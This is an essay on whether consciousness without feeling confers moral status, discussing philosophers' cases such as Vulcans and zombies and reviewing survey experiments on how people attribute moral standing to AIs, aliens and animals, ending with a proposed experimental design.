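In the revised case, Constanze is still a human with a treatable illness, and either her being human or her potential could explain the duty to cure her. She may also have desires, since van der Deijl specifies only the value of her experience. She might have friends and plans, and she might ask for the treatment.

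If the same drug would wake a patient from a dreamless coma and lead to an equally good life, most people would think doctors ought to provide it, although the patient currently has no experience. So a duty to cure Constanze does not by itself show that her neutral experience gives her a claim. We could instead suppose that there is only one dose, and that Constanze and the coma patient have the same history and prospects. A preference for treating Constanze would then suggest that her experience matters, provided she isn't also the only one who can ask for help.

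Something similar has affected the public response to real patients. In *Consciousness and Morality*, Shepherd and Levy (2020) describe a 2006 study by Owen and colleagues of a patient diagnosed as vegetative, meaning awake but apparently not conscious. The researchers asked the patient to imagine playing tennis and then visiting every room at home. The patient's brain scans were indistinguishable from those of healthy people following the same instructions. In 2010, members of the team reported that another patient had used this method to answer yes-or-no questions.

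Shepherd and Levy take the excitement over these studies to show that many people think consciousness raises a patient's moral status. But the evidence for consciousness was that the patients could follow instructions, so people learned both that a patient might be conscious and that the patient could understand and carry out a request. If a scan had shown only that a patient was seeing colours, the response might have been weaker.

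Levy has argued that people's serious interest in staying alive comes from being able to make plans, want things for the future and care how their lives go, not from experience. These abilities require information to be available for reasoning, which need not involve phenomenal consciousness. On this view, the discovery that a patient could answer questions would matter mainly as evidence of these abilities.

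### The welfare level view

Van der Deijl uses Constanze to argue against two explanations of why conscious beings matter. The first is that they matter because their consciousness is good for them. Constanze is a counterexample, since her consciousness has no overall value for her. The second, that they matter because they have the capacity for welfare, sounds more promising, because treatment could make Constanze's life go well.

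He objects that capacities can be more or less remote. Constanze has no immediate capacity for good experiences, so a view that required one would exclude her. A view that required only a more remote capacity would include her, but it would also include a frozen human embryo, which could develop into someone who enjoys life. It might also include an unconscious AI system that future technology could make conscious. The view would then give moral status to beings that are not conscious, which contradicts sentientism.

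A possible middle position is that moral status requires the relevant parts of the brain to be intact. Van der Deijl objects with the case of El, who has to stay conscious during deep surgery. A drug could switch off the brain centres that make experiences feel good or bad, or surgeons could remove these centres and put them back unharmed after the operation. El's experience would be the same either way, but if moral status depended on having the centres in place, she would keep it if they were switched off and lose it if they were removed. Van der Deijl finds it hard to believe that this difference could matter so much.

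He concludes that conscious beings matter because each has a level of welfare, even if that level is neutral, as Constanze's is. His verdict about the Neutral and the robot is also based on this view.

El's case is weaker than it seems because she has a life before and after the operation. She would still matter if she were under general anaesthetic and experienced nothing, or if surgeons briefly removed whatever parts of her brain make her conscious. The welfare level view therefore seems to need to appeal either to a capacity for consciousness or to El's past and future. If it appeals to a capacity, van der Deijl must also say how remote that capacity can be. If it appeals to her past and future, someone who thinks that affect is necessary can do the same to explain why she matters while she has no feelings.

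Kriegel also objects more generally to separating the question of who has welfare from the question of what welfare consists in. The natural way to find out who has welfare is to identify what makes a life good or bad and then ask who can have those things. If only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad, a being that can feel neither has no welfare level, not even zero. Constanze's case does not refute this objection while a cure is available, because the cure would let her feel pleasure. The harder case is someone who was born without feeling and could never acquire it.

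### Giving a Vulcan feelings

Chappell (2020), in *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status*, makes a similar argument about Vulcans, without relying on a human patient. Chappell is inclined to think that nothing in a Vulcan's life is good or bad for it in itself, so its welfare is stuck at zero. But this may be bad for the Vulcan compared with the life it could have. Anyone who could give it the capacity for feeling would have a strong moral reason to do so for the Vulcan's sake.

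There might also be some reason to make a zombie conscious, but Chappell thinks it would be like the reason to bring another happy person into existence. It would not come from concern for the zombie, because the zombie is not yet a subject. A Vulcan, by contrast, could be psychologically continuous with the being that later enjoys its life, as a child is with the adult she becomes, so the good future would belong to the Vulcan. Chappell concludes that feeling may be necessary for anything to be good or bad in itself for a being, but is not necessary for moral status.

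This argument supports more limited protection for Vulcans than Chalmers's view, on which killing a Vulcan would be monstrous whether or not it could be cured. Chappell's argument gives us a reason to cure Vulcans, and a reason not to kill those we could cure. But if a Vulcan could never acquire feelings and its life contains nothing good for it, killing it would not deprive it of anything good, so the argument does not explain why killing it would be monstrous.

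The argument also relies on the potential to feel. An affective sentientist could say that a curable Vulcan matters because it could come to feel, which would leave feeling as the basis of moral status. But an embryo could come to feel too, so this reply would seem to give embryos moral status as well. Chappell can answer that the Vulcan, unlike the embryo, is already a subject who could look forward to the change.

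But much of the Vulcan's connection to its future self comes from the rest of its mind. It would remember its old life, recognise its friends and perhaps return to the same research. A filter feeder given feelings would have almost no such links to its past. The Vulcan's claim to a better future may therefore depend on its memories and projects as well as its consciousness. A zombie that became conscious would also keep its stored information and projects, so Chappell's contrast depends on the further claim that these belong to no subject while the zombie is unconscious.

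### Choosing one's own future

Many people would refuse Siewert's operation to remove all their experience, but perhaps only because they want to keep their pleasures.

The refusal could also reflect what people currently want to achieve. Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness*, reports a version by Siewert that helps test this. A god promises that if you accept the operation, the great majority of your present desires will be fulfilled. The deal still seems terrible for the person who accepts it, even if it would be good for the rest of the world. Unfinished projects can't easily explain this reaction, because the god will make sure they succeed. But the god can't satisfy the wish to go on being conscious, and that wish may be the main reason people refuse.

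A later variation by Kriegel is a better test of experience without feeling. God has told you that you will become a zombie, but then offers to remove only your good and bad feelings instead. You would still smell freshly ground coffee, remember the first time you saw a panda and suddenly see the solution to a problem, but none of it would please you. Kriegel expects that most people would be greatly relieved by the offer. Neither future contains any feeling, so a loss of pleasure can't explain why they would prefer the second.

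However, the person who feels this relief has feelings now. People who imagine the smell of coffee may imagine enjoying it, and people who dread death may be glad of any future in which they still exist. Kriegel allows that the preference may come from failing to imagine vividly enough what life without feeling would be like. Perhaps nothing would matter to such a person, including their own existence. He adds that this does not follow from the definition of a Vulcan, because he thinks some experiences of caring are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

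Kriegel's other choices are harder to interpret. He would prefer a life that is slightly more unpleasant than pleasant to becoming a zombie, and he infers that experience has some value apart from how good or bad it feels. But this life would still contain joy and fulfilment, and people may value those more than the balance of pleasure and displeasure suggests. If the life consisted only of a mild headache, with no thoughts, friends or pleasures, the choice would be much less obvious.

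Kriegel would also choose 900 years of happiness over an immortal life as a Vulcan. If each Vulcan year were worth the same positive amount *v* to the person living it, *n* years would be worth *nv*, which eventually exceeds the value of any finite happy life. Someone who makes Kriegel's choice could reply that later years are worth less. If the first year were worth 1 and each later year half as much as the one before, even an endless life would be worth no more than 2. But Kriegel sees no obvious reason for the value to fall, since Vulcans never get bored. The preference for happiness may mean that neutral experience is worth nothing, or only that people have poor intuitions about endless lives.

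Smithies is indifferent between an unconscious coma and one with a monotonous tune in his head, but he recognises that other people might prefer the conscious one. It might then be better for them because it would satisfy a desire they have now. This would not show that consciousness is good for a creature that has never cared about it. Similarly, Smithies's own indifference may show only that he has no present desire to spend years with a tune in his head.

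A more demanding version would replace the tune with the mental life of a pure thinker. A mathematician facing a permanent coma might eagerly choose to spend decades consciously doing mathematics without feeling instead, while someone who hated the subject at school might choose the coma. Answers that depended on people's tastes in this way would be poor evidence about what is good for a being with no tastes.

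All these choices concern what is good for the person choosing, not moral status. One could get closer to moral status by asking whether a doctor may end the conscious mathematical thinking of a stranger who left no wishes about it. The doctor's own tastes should then matter less, but the patient would still be a human being with a past.

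## What survey experiments find about feeling, agency and moral standing

Almost every verdict so far comes from a philosopher who either invented the case or was replying to its inventor. Psychologists have put related questions to thousands of other people. Their studies mostly concern animals, aliens and AI systems rather than Vulcans, but they give some idea of whether people protect a being because it feels or because it plans and chooses.

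### Experience and agency

Much of this research builds on *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), in which Gray, Gray and Wegner asked people online to compare the mental capacities of characters including a baby, a robot and God. They found two groups of capacities whose ratings rose and fell together. They called one group experience, which included hunger, and the other agency, which included self-control. Theriault and Young (2014) explain that researchers went on to pair agency with moral responsibility and experience with moral rights. If these pairings fully explained moral judgments, people who thought a Vulcan lacked experience would blame it for committing a murder but see little wrong with murdering it.

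Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, argued that ordinary judgments about moral standing depend on two independent cues. One is the capacity to feel pain and pleasure, and the other is agency, by which they meant the complexity of a being's thinking and way of life. For example, they found that people thought it more wrong to harm extraterrestrials who were more intelligent. They also suggested that the two cues explain why philosophers divide into two traditions. If so, the dispute between Smithies, who stresses feeling, and Mogensen, who stresses autonomy, may come from two tendencies that most people share.

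### Ratings of real beings and things

Most of the early evidence came from Western participants, so Jaeger and Bosten surveyed 1,255 adults in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines for *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* (2026). They defined sentience as the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and agency as the capacity to navigate the world and social relationships. In all six countries, the moral standing people gave an entity was most strongly related to how sentient they thought it was. The link between sentience and moral standing is therefore probably not unique to Western participants, although agency could still matter as a weaker cue.

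Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, compared agency and experience as cues to moral standing among AI systems. Their 975 US participants each saw about half of 26 entities, which included 14 AIs, several animals, a river, a corporation and a rock. They rated each entity's agency, experience and moral patiency (the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly) from 0 to 100. For patiency, they rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserved.

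Among the AIs, with agency held constant, a 10-point higher experience rating predicted a 4.3-point higher moral patiency rating. The corresponding figure for agency was 2.0 points. But participants saw the AIs as differing more in agency than in experience. Average experience ratings ranged from 5 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 17 for a robot puppy called Jennie, and average agency ratings ranged from 22 for Jennie to 39 for Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy. Multiplying these ranges by the two coefficients gives a difference in moral patiency of about 5 points for experience and 3.5 for agency, a smaller gap than between the coefficients themselves.

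Ratings of agency and experience together explained only 18 per cent of the variation in the AIs' moral patiency, so something else must matter too. The results for other entities also suggest this. Participants rated the river, for example, very low in agency and experience but high in moral patiency. They may have been thinking of the people and animals that depend on it, in which case its moral significance would derive only from theirs.

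The correlation between these ratings also doesn't show what causes what. Participants may credit a robot puppy with feelings because they already feel protective of it. Its puppy face could also raise both ratings without either affecting the other.

### What the experience scales leave out

The larger problem for the Vulcan question is how researchers measure experience. Ladak and colleagues used two questions, one about physical or emotional pain and one about physical or emotional pleasure. On a scale like this, a Vulcan scores 0 because it feels neither, and a zombie also scores 0 because it experiences nothing. If the two have the same goals and self-control, they get identical scores on agency as well. A statistical model built on these ratings must then predict the same moral standing for both, even if people judge them differently. It must also predict the same standing for a mind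 that only perceives as for a dinner plate.

Broader scales have the opposite fault, because they combine sensing with feeling. Hunger, Gray and colleagues' example of experience, is a sensation and is usually unpleasant. A being that sees and hears but never suffers and a blind, deaf being that suffers would both get middling scores, so researchers couldn't tell from the total which one a participant had in mind.

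This mixture may reflect how people ordinarily think. In *How Does the Mind Grow?*, adults in six countries judged when various capacities first appear in a child. Their answers grouped seeing with fear, hunger and pain, apart from more reflective capacities. For *Similarities and differences in concepts of mental life among adults and children*, Weisman, Legare and colleagues questioned 711 adults and 693 children in the USA, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. In every country, the answers separated cognitive abilities from bodily sensations. People therefore seem to separate thinking from sensing readily, but the Vulcan case requires them to separate sensing from feeling good or bad, which may come much less naturally. A participant who reads that a creature can see may assume that it can also suffer.

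### Changing one feature at a time

Controlled descriptions avoid some of the problems with ratings because researchers randomly assign each being's features. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, used a conjoint experiment, a method from market research in which people choose between products that vary in many ways at once. Each of the 1,163 US participants saw 13 pairs of artificial beings and chose which being in each pair would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions varied on 11 features, of which each participant saw seven.

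The table shows how much each of eight features raised the chance that participants would choose a being. For most features, it compares having the feature "to a great extent" with not having it at all.

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Human-like body, compared with no body | 15.9 |
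| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Uses intelligence to achieve goals, "to a great extent" compared with "somewhat" | 8.4 |

Expressing emotions had about twice the effect of acting autonomously. Acting on moral judgments, which a Vulcan could also do, had the largest effect, though its lead was too small to be statistically reliable. DeGrazia's angels do only this, and he denies that they have moral status, so his view may be unusual. However, the participants only compared artificial beings with each other and could have thought that none of them mattered much.

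The researchers described the AIs' behaviour rather than their inner states, since some people think AIs could never have feelings. An AI that "expresses emotions" might feel nothing, and participants had to decide for themselves whether it felt anything. The experiment therefore shows that signs of emotion affect people's choices, but not that feeling itself does.

Ladak and colleagues suspect that people find AIs threatening and protect the ones that seem well disposed towards humans. Similarly, in four studies reported in *Cruel nature*, an animal's harmful or benevolent disposition affected the moral standing people gave it, independently of its intelligence and capacity for pain or pleasure. This suggests that disposition is another confound in Chalmers's story. His Vulcans may want to advance science, help the people around them and raise families, so readers may want to protect them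 partly because they are nice. A Vulcan that pursued only its own wealth would be just as conscious and have as much agency, but might get much less sympathy.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, came closer to separating feeling from agency. In four experiments with 2,702 participants in total, they described an artificial assistant called Corion. The autonomous version turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. The sentient version felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards. Two of the experiments varied autonomy and sentience independently, so that Corion had both, one or neither.

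Across all the experiments, sentience increased moral consideration more than autonomy did, but the effects were fairly small, and the first two experiments gave a different impression on their own. Describing Corion as autonomous raised scores on a questionnaire about the acceptable treatment of AIs by 0.44 standard deviations (254 participants). Describing it as sentient raised them by 0.24, which was not quite statistically significant (256 participants). On a second questionnaire, about fairness towards AIs, the effects were 0.33 for autonomy and 0.26 for sentience. Both questionnaires asked about robots and AIs in general, so participants who thought that Corion deserved protection but other machines did not could not say so.

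Each description also changed how participants rated the other capacity. Participants who read that Corion was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that it was not. Calling it sentient raised its perceived autonomy by about 37 points. This is good evidence that readers add features to a case. The autonomous Corion was supposed to differ from the non-autonomous one only in its agency, but many participants apparently also gave it some capacity to sense and feel. People who read about a Vulcan's plans and career could easily do the same.

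The sentient Corion had "unlimited sensing capacities" as well as moods and emotions. It gained perception and affect together, so the experiments can't show which one mattered to people.

### Aliens in a fire

Mazor, Risoli and colleagues looked at perception separately in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*. They described pairs of nearly identical alien species, one of which had an ability the other lacked. Participants then chose which of two groups to save from a fire. The group with the ability always had ten aliens. If a participant saved that group, the group without the ability was made slightly larger for the next participant. If not, it shrank by one. Over many participants, its size should settle around the point where people are equally likely to save either group.

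In the second experiment, with 212 participants, the ability to distinguish very similar shades of red had the largest effect. Participants treated ten aliens with this ability as equivalent to about 16 without it. The table gives the results for all eight features.

| What the ten aliens had | Equivalent number without it |
|---|---|
| Distinguish very similar objects | 16.2 |
| Link a light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
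| Notice dirt on their own face in a mirror | 12.6 |
| DNA with the same building blocks as human DNA | 12.2 |
| Eyes side by side, not one above the other | 11.1 |
| Red blood, not yellow | 10.9 |
| Two arms, not five | 10.1 |
| Hide when caught stealing | 9.7 |

Participants also rated how conscious each species was. The features that raised these ratings most also made participants most likely to save the aliens, except for passing the mirror test and hiding, which are signs of self-awareness. Recognizing oneself in a mirror raised perceived consciousness more than any other feature, but it had a smaller effect on rescue than distinguishing shades of red. Mazor and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the Kantian idea that moral worth depends on self-awareness. A preregistered replication with 390 participants found a similar pattern.

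The experiment shows that better perception makes a creature count for more when it probably has feelings and goals already. All the alien species fed on sweet berries, and the descriptions mentioned things they liked, such as keeping clean. The experiment doesn't show that people value seeing for its own sake in a mind without feelings or goals. It compared better sight with worse sight, since the aliens that could not tell the reds apart could still see. Some participants may also have been rewarding intelligence, because telling similar objects apart is a skill.

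Another difficulty is that Mazor and colleagues left "conscious" undefined to capture participants' own understanding of the word. The average consciousness rating was over 70 out of 100, so most participants seem to have thought all the aliens were conscious to a considerable degree. No pair compared a conscious species with an unconscious one.

Another experiment tested whether the preference for humanlike biology depends on beliefs about consciousness. Its 502 participants could save either 11 aliens with green blood, 10 with yellow blood or 10 with red blood. Most saved the largest group, but of the 57 who did not, 52 chose the aliens with red blood. More than half of those 52 had read that all three species were equally conscious and experienced the world in exactly the same way. So at least a few people favor beings that resemble humans even when the resemblance is not evidence about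 their minds.

Species seems to have a much larger effect. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with 2,217 participants, in which most people gave humans priority over animals even when the animals had equal or more advanced mental capacities. Chalmers's one-to-one choice between a human and a Vulcan would therefore be a poor survey test of the effect of consciousness, and a choice between two kinds of alien would be better.

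### Asking about consciousness directly

Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026), in *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, asked more directly whether people think consciousness is necessary or sufficient for moral status, and tried to separate its contribution from those of valence and cognition. They surveyed 1,143 paid and volunteer respondents, then repeated the key parts with another 350. The survey combined direct questions, moral dilemmas and questions about which entities have moral status.

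Consciousness was strongly associated with moral status in respondents' judgments, but they gave moral status to some things they thought were not conscious and denied it to some they thought were. Consciousness sentientism, the view that consciousness is necessary and sufficient for moral status, is therefore inaccurate as a description of public opinion. Chalmers could accept this quite easily, since he is not confident that consciousness is either necessary or sufficient.

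Hirschhorn and colleagues also found that respondents fell into distinct groups with different patterns of decisions, and that people's backgrounds predicted their group. Averaging over such groups can be misleading. Suppose half the population protects only beings that feel, and the other half protects only beings with agency. On average, feeling and agency would each make a being more likely to be protected, so they would look like two independent cues, as in Sytsma and Machery's theory, even though nobody in this population uses both.

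### An experiment with Vulcans

No published experiment seems to have put Chalmers's Vulcan cases to a large sample, or to have varied consciousness, affect and agency independently by random assignment. An experiment could vary the three features using six descriptions of beings. There are eight possible combinations, but two have affect without consciousness, which is a contradiction if affect means experience that feels good or bad. Unconscious emotions, if they exist, would need a separate experiment.

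| | No experience | Neutral experience only | Experience that includes feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agency | Unconscious organism | Perception-only mind | Feeling being without goals |
| Agency | Zombie | Vulcan | Being with feelings and goals |

All six could be aliens with the same body and the same harmless disposition. Participants would rate, from 0 to 100, how wrong it would be to kill each one painlessly to save an hour. They could also choose whom to save from a fire, in a version of Mazor and colleagues' method. Their choices would help estimate how many zombies people consider equivalent to one Vulcan.

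Let *V*, *Z*, *P* and *U* be the average ratings for the Vulcan, the zombie, the perception-only mind and the unconscious organism. *V* − *Z* is the difference that neutral experience makes to a being with agency, and *P* − *U* is the difference it makes to a being without agency. The interaction between consciousness and agency is

(*V* − *Z*) − (*P* − *U*).

Suppose the ratings were 70 for the Vulcan, 30 for the zombie and 10 for each of the other two. Neutral experience would then add 40 points when agency is present and nothing when it is absent, so the interaction would be 40. The main effect of consciousness, the average of 40 and 0, would be 20. Someone who reported only this main effect would wrongly conclude that consciousness always makes a being matter somewhat more.

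If *P* were 50 instead of 10, neutral experience would add 40 points in both rows. The interaction would then be zero, and consciousness would raise the score whether or not a being had agency. If *V* were 30, the same as the zombie, and *P* were 10, people would be giving no weight to experience without feeling. Agency would then explain why the Vulcan scored higher than the unconscious organism. The right-hand column would show how much feeling adds, and whether it adds as much to a being without goals as to one with them.

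Interactions can also be artefacts of the rating scale. If the zombie already scored 90 out of 100, the Vulcan could score at most 10 points more, and experience would seem to matter less for agents than it really does. An interaction is more trustworthy if *P* equals *U* but *V* is clearly higher than *Z*, because stretching or compressing parts of the scale could not make that pattern disappear. It is also the pattern to expect if consciousness counts only together with agency.

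Such a study would need to be large. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 250 people in each of two groups. The sentience effects on moral consideration in Pauketat and colleagues' second experiment were about that size. An interaction depends on four averages instead of two, so detecting one of the same size takes about 500 people per group, or 3,000 for all six descriptions. Each participant could also judge the other five beings after the first, which would show whether individuals combine the features or different people care about different ones. Researchers would still need to analyze the first answers separately, since people who see all six descriptions may guess what the study is about and try to be consistent.

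Participants would also have to say whether they had imagined the Vulcan seeing anything or ever being pleased or upset, and whether they had imagined the perception-only mind wanting anything. The Corion experiments suggest that many people would get some of this wrong. Reporting the results both with and without these people would be better than simply excluding them, because those who remained in each group might differ in more than the description they had read.

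Participants might also misunderstand the word "experience". According to the blog post *Consciousness and Moral Cognition*, Sytsma and Machery have claimed that ordinary people don't have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. If that is right, participants might take "the zombie has no experiences" to mean that it has led a sheltered life or is asleep. The descriptions would then need concrete examples, such as a creature that avoids obstacles although nothing ever looks any way to it.

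The design would still treat agency as a single feature. The Vulcan has goals, reasoning and self-government, as well as conscious thoughts, that the perception-only mind lacks. If the Vulcan scored much higher, further experiments would have to add these features one at a time, for example with a pure thinker that wants nothing, or a Vulcan whose planning is all unconscious.

### What popular verdicts can settle

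Even a perfect experiment would not establish which beings matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* explains that one can answer that people's failure to make the right judgment doesn't falsify a moral theory, because people often judge badly. Most people, for example, give priority to humans. If majority opinion decided the question, species would matter in itself, which few of the philosophers in this debate would accept.

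Survey results are more useful for checking claims about where an intuition comes from. Wiblin suspected that people want to spare Vulcans because they picture agents who will resist being thwarted, and Smithies suspects that people confuse Vulcans with humans. Both are psychological claims that experiments can test. If people stopped protecting Vulcans once they understood that Vulcans never feel pleased or upset, the original intuition would be poor evidence against affective sentientism. If they kept protecting Vulcans but not perception-only minds, the intuition would be better evidence about agency or conscious thought than about consciousness in general.

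People's verdicts might also depend on the act they are judging. In *Murdering and Murderable Minds*, LaTourelle (2022) argues from several experiments that the minds people perceive in others cannot explain some important intuitions about unjustifiable killing. Most of Chalmers's cases involve killing, so part of the reaction to them may come from a general rule against killing anyone who resembles a person. Researchers could test whether the concern extends beyond killing by asking whether someone may break a promise to a Vulcan or ought to help it finish its book.

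Finding the cause of an intuition does not show that the intuition is mistaken. If agency explained the intuition about Vulcans, Smithies could call this a bias, while Mogensen could say that people were responding to what matters. Chalmers would lose some of his support for the importance of consciousness, but affective sentientists would still have to explain why an agent without feelings should not count morally.
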